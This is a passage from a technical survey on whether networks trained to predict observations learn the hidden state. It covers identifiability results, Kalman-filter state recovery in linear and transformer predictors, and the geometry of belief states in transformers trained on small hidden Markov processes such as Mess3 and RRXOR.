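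The theorem assumes the number of hidden variables is known. With eight hidden variables and fewer than eight units, the network kept as many dimensions of the state as it had units and dropped the rest. With more units, up to 16, recovery stayed near 0.99 and the surplus dimensions collapsed. On the spiral, which has two hidden variables, the network instead filled the surplus units with nonlinear functions of the state. Reverse R² fell to between 0.61 and 0.73, but the state remained readable.

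In both cases, Klindt and colleagues could find the number of hidden variables without observing them. They used the participation ratio, a count of dimensions that equals the number of units when all directions have the same variance. The ratio equaled the number of units until there were more units than hidden variables, after which it was lower than the number of units.

In one variant, which is closer to a sequence predictor, the researchers added a learned predictor that maps the current activations to the next ones. Recovery barely changed: it was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. But they have no proof for these variants, and they point out that a nonlinear predictor could compensate for a distortion of the state without changing the loss. The layers that turn a sequence predictor's activations into a forecast could do the same.

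### Why a rotation leaves single units without meaning

Suppose a network tracks the positions of a cup and a knife with two units, and the unknown rotation is 45 degrees. One unit holds the sum of the two positions and the other their difference, each divided by √2. Each unit's correlation with each position is about 0.71 in absolute value. A controller that changes one unit to move the cup also moves the knife. With 100 hidden variables, a typical rotation spreads each variable over all 100 units, with correlations of around 0.1.

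The distribution of the activations does not determine the rotation. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain in *DSReg* that a standard Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, so no statistic of the cloud can distinguish one set of axes from another. The Gaussian assumption makes the linear match possible, but it also removes the asymmetry that ordinary independent component analysis relies on. If the variables also have the same dynamics, as the LeJEPA theorem requires, their movement over time can't identify the axes either.

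Variables could be told apart if they changed at clearly different speeds. Slow feature analysis, an older method that Klindt and colleagues compare with theirs, extracts the slowest variable first, removes everything that depends on it, and repeats. In theory this recovers individual variables, but errors accumulate from one round to the next, and the method has worked for six variables at most.

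### Using what each variable affects

DSReg looks for the missing information in how the observations depend on the hidden variables. Zheng and colleagues define a hidden variable's footprint as the set of observed quantities that change when it changes. Their main condition, Structural Diversity, is that no two hidden variables have the same footprint. The method starts from activations that equal the state up to a rotation, then searches for the rotation that gives the smallest total footprint.

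Suppose one variable affects the first two of three sensors and another affects all three. Their footprints total five entries. If a rotation mixes the variables, both mixtures affect all three sensors, and the total rises to six. The method therefore selects the unmixed variables, which have the smaller total. If both variables affected all three sensors, every mixture would also total six, and the method could not separate the variables.

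A second condition is that each sensor's sensitivities to the different variables must not be fixed multiples of one another, or cancel in any other sum with fixed weights. This excludes linear sensors that respond to more than one variable, because their sensitivities are constants, and two constants are always multiples of each other. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under both conditions, the smallest total identifies every variable up to its order and sign.

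Zheng and colleagues estimate the sensitivities by regression on neighboring data points and leave the trained encoder unchanged. They minimize the sum of the sensitivities' absolute values because the number of nonzero entries is hard to optimize. In simulations, the method recovered nearly every variable when the footprints differed, even when they differed in only one observed quantity. When two variables had the same footprint, it recovered only the plane they span. On encoders trained from images with eight hidden variables, it came within 0.001 of a rotation fitted with the true labels.

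Whether real systems have distinct footprints depends on the sensors. A single sensor allows only one footprint that isn't empty, and three sensors allow seven. In raw video, the horizontal and vertical positions of an object that can appear anywhere affect the same pixels, so their footprints coincide. Lighting is easier to handle because, although it affects every pixel, the condition allows one footprint to contain another. The method also needs the LeJEPA assumptions, because it can't correct activations that are a curved function of the state.

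### Using actions

Actions offer another way to separate the hidden variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) studies a JEPA-style network that receives each action and predicts the probability distribution of its own next activations. A second term in the objective rewards activations that spread out and so retain information. The hidden variables don't have to be Gaussian, and they can influence one another from one step to the next, which the LeJEPA theorem doesn't allow. The observation must still determine the state.

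For a system with d hidden variables, the theorem requires 2d + 1 actions whose effects differ enough. For each action, the first and second derivatives of each variable's log transition probability form a vector of 2d numbers. The differences between the first action's vector and the 2d others must form an invertible matrix. Each unit is then an invertible function of a single hidden variable, but which unit corresponds to which variable is unknown.

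If the noise is Gaussian, the condition requires actions to change how unpredictable each variable is, as well as its expected value. The second derivative depends only on the noise variance, so if actions change only the expected next state, half of the matrix's rows are zero and the condition fails. Steering and motor commands mostly shift the expected next state, and it's unclear how often ordinary controls alter the noise in enough different ways.

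The tests suggest that partial variation still helps. Liu and colleagues paired units with variables and averaged the rank correlations within the pairs. The average was 0.857 with five distinct actions, which are too few to satisfy the theorem if there are more than two hidden variables, and it rose to 0.959 with fifty. Recovery fell when actions changed only the expected state or only the noise. It also fell, from 0.958 to 0.531, as the researchers removed observed quantities and the observations no longer determined the state.

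A high overall readout score doesn't mean that each unit represents a single state variable. In a simulated robotics task, a different JEPA-style model had a nonlinear readout score of 0.989 for the full state, but its average unit-to-variable correlation was only 0.485. The model had almost all of the information about the state, but its units mixed the variables.

### What is proved for next-token prediction

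The results so far concern networks that predict their own representations. For next-token prediction, the training task of language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove an approximate result about the final layer of activations. They assume that a set of discrete hidden concepts generates both the context and the next token, and that the two are independent once the concepts are known. A hidden Markov model has this form if the concept is the state that emits the next symbol. Under their conditions:

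activations ≈ A × (log probabilities of all concept combinations, given the context) + b

The target here is the logarithm of the belief state, not the true state. The logarithm arises because, in these models, the difference between two tokens' log probabilities is a linear function of the final activations. If enough tokens have sufficiently different output weights, these differences determine the activations. Two further conditions link the token probabilities to the concepts. The context and next token together must nearly determine which concepts are present, and the tokens used in the argument must differ little in what they imply about the concepts.

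The first of these conditions fails in many noisy systems. In the earlier two-state example, the final activations need to encode only the log odds that the next letter is "a". Those log odds are 0.57 times the log odds of state A after one "a", and 0.50 times after an endless run of "a". The relationship is nearly linear, but not exactly, because the letters never determine the state with certainty.

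The matrix A also does not have to be invertible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, far more than the few thousand activations in a typical layer, so many different beliefs can produce the same activations. The result is therefore weaker than the linear guarantee in the table.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models with 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one concept. For each concept, they compared the direction between the paired words with the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same words. Each classifier's weights aligned much more with its own concept's direction than with the others. This is consistent with the theorem, but there are other explanations. The weights of a classifier trained on two groups of words tend to point from one group to the other anyway, and unrelated directions in a space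 with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The test therefore can't establish that the activations follow log probabilities.

### What a bottleneck adds

Gao and colleagues prove a result that needs no assumptions about how the hidden variables are distributed. Their condition, which they call strict mediation, is that a model must write down a state and then forecast from only that state and the next action. If two histories led to the same written state but required different forecasts, the model would get at least one wrong. So if a model forecasts perfectly, its state must contain everything in the history that is relevant to the next observation. The same argument applies to recurrent networks.

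This guarantee is weaker than any in the table. The state can still contain irrelevant details, and it is only guaranteed to be sufficient for predicting the next observation. The guarantee extends to later observations only if the model also predicts its own next state accurately.

Gao and colleagues tested language models on text-based games whose simulators log the true state. They scored both forecasts and written states by F1, which combines the share of stated facts that are correct with the share of required facts that the model states. On the harder TextWorld examples, a 32-billion-parameter model with the bottleneck scored 0.706 on forecasts and 0.531 on written states. When it could also consult the history, it scored 0.693 and 0.425. The bottleneck improved the written states with little change in the forecasts, though the two versions also differed in training method. The researchers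 restricted the written states to the simulator's vocabulary, which fixed in advance what each entry could mean, whereas activations have no such vocabulary.

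## Does a linear next-observation predictor learn the Kalman filter's state?

A linear network trained only to forecast a linear system's observations can learn the Kalman filter's state estimate in its hidden units, up to an invertible linear map. Sattar and colleagues prove this for a two-layer network. Unlike the LeJEPA theorem, their result concerns predicting observations and allows the state variables to influence one another. But it covers one system at a time and describes the best possible fit, which a training run may not reach.

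### The filter as a weighted sum of past data

If we collect the terms that contain the estimate x̂ in the Kalman filter's update, we get its predictor form:

x̂(t+1) = (A − FC) x̂(t) + B u(t) + F y(t)

The gain F depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Let P be the covariance of the estimation error x − x̂ once it has settled to a constant value. The forecast error then has covariance CPCᵀ + Σv, and F and P satisfy:

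F = A P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + Σv)⁻¹

P = A P Aᵀ + Σw − F (C P Cᵀ + Σv) Fᵀ

The second line is a Riccati equation. It balances the uncertainty that new disturbances add at each step against the uncertainty that each measurement removes. Noisier instruments make F smaller, so a surprising measurement changes the estimate less.

In the earlier one-variable system, the state keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and both noises have variance 1. P is then 1.48, F is 0.9 × 1.48 / 2.48 = 0.54, and A − FC is 0.36. The update is x̂(t+1) = 0.36 x̂(t) + 0.54 y(t). Substituting the same formula for each earlier estimate in turn gives:

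x̂(t) = 0.54 y(t−1) + 0.19 y(t−2) + 0.07 y(t−3) + …

After ten substitutions, the remaining old estimate has a weight of only about 0.00004, so the last ten observations determine x̂ almost exactly. The same substitution works for any number of variables. Let z(t) be a vector of the last L inputs and outputs, and let W be the matrix of their weights. Then:

x̂(t) = W z(t) + (A − FC)ᴸ x̂(t−L)

The last term shrinks as L grows, provided the filter is stable.

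Valente, Ostojic and Pillow (2021), in *Probing the relationship between latent linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models*, show that x̂ generally depends on the whole past, so a linear predictor that sees only the latest observation is usually less accurate than the filter. In the one-variable system, the best such predictor has an error variance of 2.68, compared with 2.48 for the filter. Valente et al. also identify two cases in which the latest observation is enough. Either the instruments are noiseless and together determine the state, or there are so many measurements per state variable that the noise averages out. These cases are weak tests because a network could match the filter's estimate without combining observations over time.

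### A bottleneck between past and future

If we treat future inputs as unpredictable, the best forecasts of the next H observations given x̂(t) are C x̂(t), CA x̂(t), …, CAᴴ⁻¹ x̂(t). Let O be the stack of C, CA, …, CAᴴ⁻¹. The forecasts are then approximately O W z(t). Since O has n columns and W has n rows, these forecasts depend on the past only through the n entries of W z(t).

The table gives the weights in the one-variable system for forecasting three observations from the last three.

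| Forecast of | Weight on y(t−1) | Weight on y(t−2) | Weight on y(t−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y(t) | 0.538 | 0.195 | 0.071 |
| y(t+1) | 0.484 | 0.175 | 0.064 |
| y(t+2) | 0.436 | 0.158 | 0.057 |

Each row is 0.9 times the row above it, so a network needs only one hidden unit to reproduce the whole table. That unit could hold x̂ and produce the three forecasts with weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81, or it could equally hold 2x̂ and use weights half as large. Rescaling the unit in this way is the one-dimensional case of a similarity transformation.

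Sattar and colleagues' network has the same structure. A matrix G₁ turns z(t) into activations, and a matrix G₂ turns the activations into forecasts, with no nonlinearity between them. Training minimizes the average squared difference between G₂G₁z(t) and the H observations that follow. In their simulations with four state variables, two inputs, three measurements, L = 10 and H = 5, the network receives 50 numbers and produces 15. Using four hidden units reduces the linear map's degrees of freedom from 750 to 244. If G₂G₁ equals OW and has rank n, then W = SG₁ for some invertible S, so the activations are x̂ in different coordinates.

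### Whether training finds the factors

The loss is not a convex function of the two matrices, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. For example, suppose a network has one weight in each layer and a loss of (w − g₂g₁)²/2, where w is the correct overall weight. Every pair with g₂g₁ = w is a global minimum. The gradient is also zero when both weights are zero, but this point is a strict saddle, meaning the loss curves downward in some direction. If w is positive, increasing both weights together lowers the loss, so a small random disturbance is enough to let training escape.

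Sattar and colleagues show that, at any fixed width within their limit, every stationary point of the full problem is either a strict saddle or a global minimum, with high probability over the training data. They apply an existing theorem on two-layer linear networks, which requires the training data to vary in every direction of z.

For unconstrained losses with this structure, gradient descent with small random disturbances provably reaches a global minimum. But the recovery theorem limits the size of the weights, and Sattar and colleagues leave convergence under that limit as an open problem. In their experiments, they used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero at each step. The theory therefore describes what the best fit contains, but only experiments can show whether training reaches that fit.

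### The recovery theorem and its conditions

The theorem holds for the network with the lowest training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, there is an invertible S such that, on any new sequence:

‖x̂(t) − S G₁ z(t)‖² ≤ c × H‖Σξ‖ / (λσT) × [r(d₁ + d₂) log(TΛ) + log(T/δ)] × ‖z(t)‖²

Here T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Σξ is the covariance of the part of the next H observations that the past cannot predict. λ is the smallest variance that z has in any direction, and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of OW. r is the largest width in the search, and the network has d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs. Λ depends on the system but enters the bound only through its logarithm. Apart from the logarithms, the bound on the unsquared error falls as 1/√T, so a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times smaller.

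The disturbances, instrument errors and control inputs in the data must be independent and Gaussian, with some variance in every direction. Gaussian noise makes the Kalman filter the best possible estimator, and varied inputs make it possible to learn the effect of each control. For example, a predictor can't learn what a plane's rudder does from flights in which the pilot never moved it.

The system must be observable, noise must reach any part of the state that does not decay by itself, and no eigenvalue of A may exceed 1 in magnitude. The first two conditions ensure that the filter is stable and the influence of old data fades, while the third stops the observations from growing exponentially. The history length L must grow in proportion to log T, and it must be longer when the influence of old data fades slowly. Otherwise the error from cutting off the past would eventually exceed the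 error from limited data.

The network must have exactly n hidden units, and both O and W must have rank n. For an observable system with noise in every direction, H ≥ n and L ≥ n guarantee these ranks. If O has a lower rank, some combination of state variables has no effect on the forecasts, so discarding it does not increase the loss. But forecasting further ahead than necessary loosens the bound, because later observations contain more unpredictable noise.

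Finally, the error in G₂G₁ must be at most half of σ. A state direction that barely affects the forecasts makes σ small, so the network needs more data to distinguish that direction from noise.

### How closely the activations matched the filter

Sattar and colleagues tested the result on randomly generated systems with four state variables and on two models from ControlGym, a collection of control benchmarks. They trained each network on a single sequence with random inputs and gave it as many hidden units as the system had state variables. They then ran the system for 1,000 steps with a new input, a sine wave of growing amplitude, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the Kalman filter's estimates.

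| System | State variables | Mean R², H = 1 | Mean R², H = 5 | Lowest R² for one variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random systems | 4 | 0.999 | 0.998 | above 0.995 |
| Underwater vehicle | 8 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.980 (H = 1), 0.974 (H = 5) |
| Aircraft | 10 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.821 (H = 1), 0.836 (H = 5) |

On the random systems, the average distance between the fitted activations and the filter estimates fell as the training sequence got longer. This is consistent with the theorem, although the experiment was not designed to check the 1/√T rate.

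The aircraft's tenth variable is the one clear exception to the close match, and Sattar and colleagues do not explain it. This variable may have little effect on the forecasts, which would make it slow to learn according to the bound.

The theorem does not cover the underwater vehicle, because its instruments have no noise. They therefore measure some combinations of its state variables exactly, which may make the test easier. For both ControlGym models, H = 5 is also shorter than the 8 or 10 steps that would guarantee the rank condition, though systems with several instruments can meet it in fewer.

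### How much the test itself contributes

Someone with only observations would not know how many hidden units to use. Sattar and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 10 on the random systems, and the true width of 4 had the lowest average training loss, 0.618. But width 7 reached 0.621, and the standard deviation across ten training sequences was about 0.04 at both widths, so the difference is too small to identify the right width.

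Training in the search may also have missed the best fit. A wider network can copy a narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero, so the lowest possible training loss can't rise with width on the same data. But the average training loss rose from 0.618 at width 4 to 0.692 at width 5. Either some runs stopped short of the minimum or the training sequences differed in difficulty.

Another concern is that Sattar and colleagues fitted and scored the map on the same test sequence. With four state variables, the map has 16 entries and the sequence has about 1,000 steps, so ordinary overfitting should be slight. The larger risk is that the map relies on correlations that happen to hold in that sequence but would fail with other inputs.

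The one-step results on the random systems suggest that this risk is real. When H = 1, O is C, a 3 × 4 matrix. Its rank is at most 3, so the theorem's condition fails and one combination of the four state variables has no effect on the forecast. Sattar and colleagues warn that the state may not be recoverable when H is too small. Yet the mean R² with H = 1 was 0.999, slightly higher than with H = 5, which satisfies the condition.

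The sine-wave input may explain part of this score. When a sine wave drives a stable linear system, every state variable eventually becomes a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine at the input's frequency. Two activations that oscillate at that frequency, but out of step with each other, are then enough to reconstruct all the state variables. The slow growth in amplitude changes this only a little. Noise adds variation that the sine wave does not determine, but the published scores do not separate recovery of that variation from recovery of the sine-driven part.

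Differences in scale could also make a missing direction hard to detect. Sattar and colleagues rescaled each random A so that its largest eigenvalue had size 1, so disturbances in at least one direction never fade. Disturbances with a variance of 0.05 per step can accumulate to a variance of about 50 after 1,000 steps. A direction that keeps half its value at each step has a variance of only 0.07. If a state variable is the sum of the two, a readout that misses the second direction entirely will typically still score above 0.99.

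A stricter test would be to fit the map on one sequence and score it on another with independent random inputs. The test should also separately score the combination of state variables that the one-step forecast does not depend on. If the network has learned only what lowers its training loss, that score should be much lower for H = 1 than for H = 5.

### A match with the estimate

Even a perfect result in this test would show that the network matches the filter estimate x̂, not the true state x. In the one-variable system, a network that held x̂ exactly would score an R² of 0.72 against x, because the estimation error accounts for 1.48 of x's variance of 5.26.

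The two-layer network also differs from the filter by recomputing the estimate from the last L inputs and outputs at each step, rather than updating a stored x̂. Sattar and colleagues note that this takes more parameters and memory than the filter, even though the two give nearly the same result.

### Transformers that can represent the filter

A transformer could in principle compute the filter estimate too, and Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, construct one that does so for any observable linear system. It has a single attention layer, which averages earlier entries using weights that depend on the data. Each entry pairs a past observation with the transformer's own state estimate from that time. From each pair, the layer computes x̃, the estimate that one Kalman update would give. It then averages these results, with the weight on entry i proportional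 to:

exp(−β ‖x̃(i) − x̃(t)‖²)

When β is large, almost all the weight falls on the newest result or on others nearly identical to it, so the average is close to a true Kalman update. Because the filter is stable, small errors do not build up. Goel and Bartlett prove that if β is large enough, the estimates stay within any chosen distance ε of the Kalman filter's at all times. Their formula for a sufficient β grows as 1/ε², so making ε ten times smaller makes that β a hundred times larger.

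Goel and Bartlett's construction gives little reason to expect that training would produce the same solution. Its weights already contain the system's matrices and the Kalman gain, and its input includes earlier state estimates, which an ordinary sequence predictor never receives. Goel and Bartlett leave it to future work to study what a transformer learns from data.

*Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (Akram and Vikalo, 2024) shows how to construct a transformer that approximates the Kalman filter for different systems without changing its weights, because its input includes each system's matrices and noise levels. The construction breaks the filter into matrix products, transposes, divisions and weighted sums, each of which attention heads can approximate. It lists 17 operations for each measurement, or 680 for a sequence of 40. The transformer trained in the paper has 32 layers,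 so it can't follow this procedure literally, even when its forecasts resemble the filter's.

### What trained transformers have shown

Experiments with trained transformers usually set a harder task than Sattar and colleagues did. The network trains on sequences from many systems and then forecasts a new one, so it must infer the system's rules as well as its current state. Balim, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on 20,000 random linear systems with ten state variables and five measurements in *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* On new systems, its forecast error matched the Kalman filter's after about 20 observations, even though only the filter had the exact equations.

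The match was less close when past disturbances affected the observations for longer and when the noise level differed from that in training, especially when the noise was stronger.

*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (Tang, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer with a selective state-space model, a recurrent design in which the current input controls how the memory changes. The systems had five state variables and three measurements. Both networks' errors levelled off after a short initial period. The Kalman filter, which had full knowledge of each system, had the lowest error.

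Tang and colleagues trained a transformer and a state-space model on sequences of 30 steps and tested them on 50. The transformer's error rose clearly after step 30, while the state-space model's stayed fairly stable. The steady-state Kalman filter applies the same update at every step, so if the transformer had learned that update in a general form, its error would not have risen past the training length. Its good forecasts within the first 30 steps therefore came from a computation that depended on the sequence lengths it was trained on.

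Akram and Vikalo also found that the number of unknowns matters. When they gave their transformer the transition matrix and noise levels, its forecasts approached the Kalman filter's as the sequence grew. Leaving out only the noise levels made little difference. When they also left out the transition matrix, forecasts for systems with eight state variables were closest to those of stochastic gradient descent, used here as a simple regression method that ignores how the state changes. With two state variables, the forecasts again approached the filter's.

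These experiments compare forecasts or forecast errors, and none tests whether a next-observation predictor's activations contain x̂. In Balim and colleagues' systems, a forecast has five numbers and the state has ten, so even a perfect forecast leaves much of the estimate undetermined. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the state-space model, because everything it retains from earlier observations must pass through its recurrent memory. That memory could still hold the information in a nonlinear form that a linear readout would miss.

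Akram and Vikalo trained one transformer to output the state, using the true states as targets, and its estimates approached the Kalman filter's as the sequence grew. Liu, Walker and Jain (2026), in *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, also trained recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models on true states, taken from five nonlinear simulations. The best networks came close to strong classical filters on several systems, but on a simulated quadrotor the best network's error was about 20 times that of a filter with the correct equations. These results show that such networks can estimate states when trained on true states, but they are not evidence that the networks learn to do so from forecasting alone.

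Anyone looking for x̂ in a transformer's activations would first have to choose the right filter. Balim et al. and Tang et al. both ran tests with noise that was correlated over time, and the trained networks beat a standard Kalman filter that treated the noise as independent. The best estimator for such a system also has to track the recent noise, so its state has more dimensions than x. Comparing the activations with the standard filter's x̂ would use the wrong target and could make a good predictor look like a poor match.

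State recovery is also harder to test when one network handles many systems, because observations determine each system's state only up to its own similarity transformation. A readout that works on one system may therefore fail on another even if the network tracks both states. A tester could fit a separate readout for each system, or train one readout to predict the filter's forecasts of the next several observations. These forecasts do not depend on the choice of state coordinates, and for an observable system, enough of them determine x̂. Sattar and colleagues leave state recovery on new systems to future work.

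## Do transformers and recurrent networks represent beliefs about a hidden Markov state?

Transformers and recurrent networks trained to predict the output of small hidden Markov models encode the belief state in their activations, and a linear readout can usually recover it closely. This evidence is more direct than that for transformers and the Kalman filter, because researchers compared the exact beliefs with the networks' activations, not just with their forecasts. But the systems are tiny, and in most of them the forecast of the next symbol already determines the belief.

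### Why beliefs form a shape

A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the center represents equal odds. With more states, the triangle becomes a simplex, its counterpart in higher dimensions. Every sequence of observations leads to one belief, so a system's rules determine a set of points in the simplex, called the system's belief-state geometry.

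Most of the experiments use the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

If the three states start out equally likely, one "a" raises the probability of state 1 to 0.85, and a second "a" raises it to 0.975. If a "b" follows the first "a" instead, the probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. After an "a", the probability of state 1 is at least 0.37, whatever the belief was before. An "a" therefore maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller one that reaches almost to state 1's corner, and "b" and "c" do the same at the other corners. Two letters give nine still smaller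 triangles, three letters give 27, and so on, so the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

In other systems, the possible beliefs form simpler shapes. The process described earlier, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, allows only a handful of beliefs because an observer is soon certain of the position in the cycle.

### The fractal in a trained transformer

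In 2024, Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in a transformer they had trained to predict Mess3 letters. Its residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, has 64 numbers at each position. They ran the transformer on every possible input, calculated the exact belief for each, and used least squares to fit a linear readout from the residual stream to the beliefs. The readout includes added constants, so it is an affine map, which can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but can't bend it.

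The fitted points closely resembled the true fractal. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest, the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input was paired with another input's belief, the regression mapped every point to the center of the triangle, so it could not reproduce the fractal from arbitrary labels. The shape was blurred early in training and sharpened as the forecasts improved.

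Tests on Mess3 can't show that the network holds more than its next forecast, because the belief and the forecast are linear functions of each other. The probability of each letter is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the matching state. A linear match between activations and beliefs still isn't automatic, because a transformer's output layer works with the logarithms of probabilities. In a plot of those logarithms, the sides of the triangle bow outward, and their midpoints lie about 40 per cent farther from the center than those of straight sides. The activations must therefore contain something besides the log probabilities for an affine map to recover the straight-sided shape.

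The readout recovers the finest detail from directions along which the activations barely vary. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) reexamined Shai and colleagues' network. Ordinary least squares can put a large weight on any direction that improves the fit, however little the activations vary along it. In this network, 91.5 per cent of the readout's squared weight fell on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. When they instead used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so favors directions with more variance, the error was about 40 times larger and the recovered triangle was visibly distorted.

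Even so, the ridge readout explained at least 97 per cent of the variance in the beliefs, since its mean squared error was 0.004 and each probability has a variance of at least 0.13. The network's strong directions therefore encode a slightly distorted version of the beliefs. When Emneby and colleagues changed the activations, only changes along the ridge readout's directions had much effect on the forecasts.

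### A process in which the forecast is not enough

In Shai and colleagues' second process, different beliefs about the hidden state can give the same forecast for the next symbol. The process, called Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins and has just seen its first bit. Seeing a 0 and seeing a 1 lead to different beliefs, but under both, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The beliefs differ in what they imply about the third bit, which will equal the second if the first was 0 and be its opposite if the first was 1. RRXOR has five hidden states, and an observer can hold 36 different beliefs about them.

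Shai and colleagues found no single layer of the trained transformer that gave a good linear readout of these beliefs, but the readout succeeded when they joined the activations of all layers into one vector. For every pair of beliefs, they then compared the distance between the recovered points with the distance between the true beliefs, which gave an R² of 0.95. The R² was only 0.31 when they compared the distances between recovered points with the distances between next-bit forecasts.

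This comparison favors the beliefs somewhat, because the researchers fitted the readout to beliefs and not to forecasts. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many activations to use. But the readout error fell as the network's forecasts improved during training, while the number of activations stayed the same, so the extra activations can't explain the result by themselves.

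The spread across layers makes sense for a transformer. The last layer at each position has to produce just the next forecast, so it can discard distinctions that affect only later forecasts. Attention still lets later positions recover those distinctions from the earlier layers. A tester who examined only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the network had no belief state.

### Does every good predictor have to show this shape?

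Any accurate record of the hidden states' probabilities will trace the fractal when plotted, because Bayes' rule generates the fractal from the system's transition and emission probabilities. The picture therefore adds little evidence beyond a good regression score. *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure*, by John and David, explains this point. John at first misunderstood the result, but an exchange with Shai persuaded him that it was as interesting as the picture suggested.

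The objection doesn't explain why the probabilities should be linearly readable. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts RRXOR perfectly, but its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, and the experiments provide evidence about the solutions that gradient descent finds. An optimal recurrent network could also store its predictive information in a nonlinear form.

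### How attention assembles a belief

In Bayesian updating, each belief depends on the one before, but an attention layer collects information from all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how one-layer transformers deal with this mismatch on several versions of Mess3.

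They found that attention treats each past letter as separate evidence and adds up the results:

π + Σ ζⁿ (belief from the letter n steps back − π)

Here π is the starting belief, which gives every state equal probability, and each term uses the belief an observer would hold after seeing only that letter. The factor ζ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix and sets how quickly old evidence loses relevance. It equals 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states.

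In one version, x is 0.15, so ζ is 0.55, and each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6. The table compares the sum with the exact belief in state 1.

| Letters so far | Sum of separate evidence | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| a, a | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| a, b | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| b, a | 0.527 | 0.513 |
| an endless run of a | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum overstates repeated evidence because it does not account for what earlier letters already established. It also produces a fractal, because each step shrinks the old total by the same factor and adds one of three vectors, which repeats the pattern at smaller scales. This fractal has a different shape from the one the exact beliefs form.

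The trained networks followed this scheme closely. Their attention weights fell with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which letters had appeared. The vectors that attention added formed three clusters, one at each corner of a triangle. The multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately after attention, then transformed the intermediate fractal into the shape of the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this last step.

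Both shapes appeared in principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using the true beliefs. The belief shape therefore accounts for much of the activity in these networks, which a good readout score alone would not establish.

The formula works best when each state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gradually worsens outside that range. This may be partly because the sum can exceed 1, which a probability cannot. With the settings of the original Mess3 experiment, an endless run of "a" would give state 1 a value of 3.8.

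The test is sharper when x is greater than one third, which makes ζ negative. A letter that is evidence for state 1 then makes that state less likely one step later and more likely two steps later, so its contribution has to alternate in sign. A single attention head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. As the theory predicts, transformers with one head formed an incomplete belief shape and made worse forecasts. With two heads, the network recovered the full pattern because the heads added vectors in opposite directions.

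Shai and Riechers co-wrote all the main studies of belief geometry described so far, so independent replications are valuable. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as many steps as the original experiment. The forecasts and the linear readout of the beliefs improved smoothly and together.

In one run that continued for 100 million steps, the readout error eventually stopped falling, rose and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts points out that a finite transformer can't express the exact Bayesian belief, and suggests that the activations passed close to it on their way to a slightly different solution. A simple model of this idea reproduces the overall pattern but not the measured curve. If the idea is right, a small readout error may remain even after training is complete.

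### When no finite hidden Markov model exists

Some processes have a small generalized hidden Markov model but no ordinary one with finitely many states. The Bloch Walk process, for example, emits four symbols and can be generated by a single quantum bit. Its generalized model has three dimensions, but normalization fixes one of them, so the state is a point in a disk. The Moon process also has a three-dimensional generalized model, but no finite quantum system can generate it. Both processes produce ordinary sequences of symbols, and "quantum" describes only the mathematics of the compact model.

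Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and several types of recurrent network on both processes. One of the recurrent networks was the LSTM, which has gates that control what it remembers. Affine maps from the activations recovered the compact state closely. The angles between pairs of recovered states also closely matched the angles between the true ones, with R² between 0.99 and 1.

The first baseline was a classical approximation whose state is the last three symbols, which gives the Bloch Walk 64 possible states. Its match between angles was much poorer, with R² between 0.42 and 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process. The second baseline, an untrained network, also gave a poor fit. During training on the Bloch Walk, the readout error fell by more than 80 per cent in the first 20 to 40 passes through the data.

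The "true" state of such a process depends partly on how we describe it. An ordinary hidden Markov model of the Bloch Walk, with infinitely many states, would give each sequence the same probability as the smallest linear description does. The networks matched the linear description. A tester who considered only ordinary hidden Markov models could find a poor fit and wrongly conclude that the networks tracked no state.

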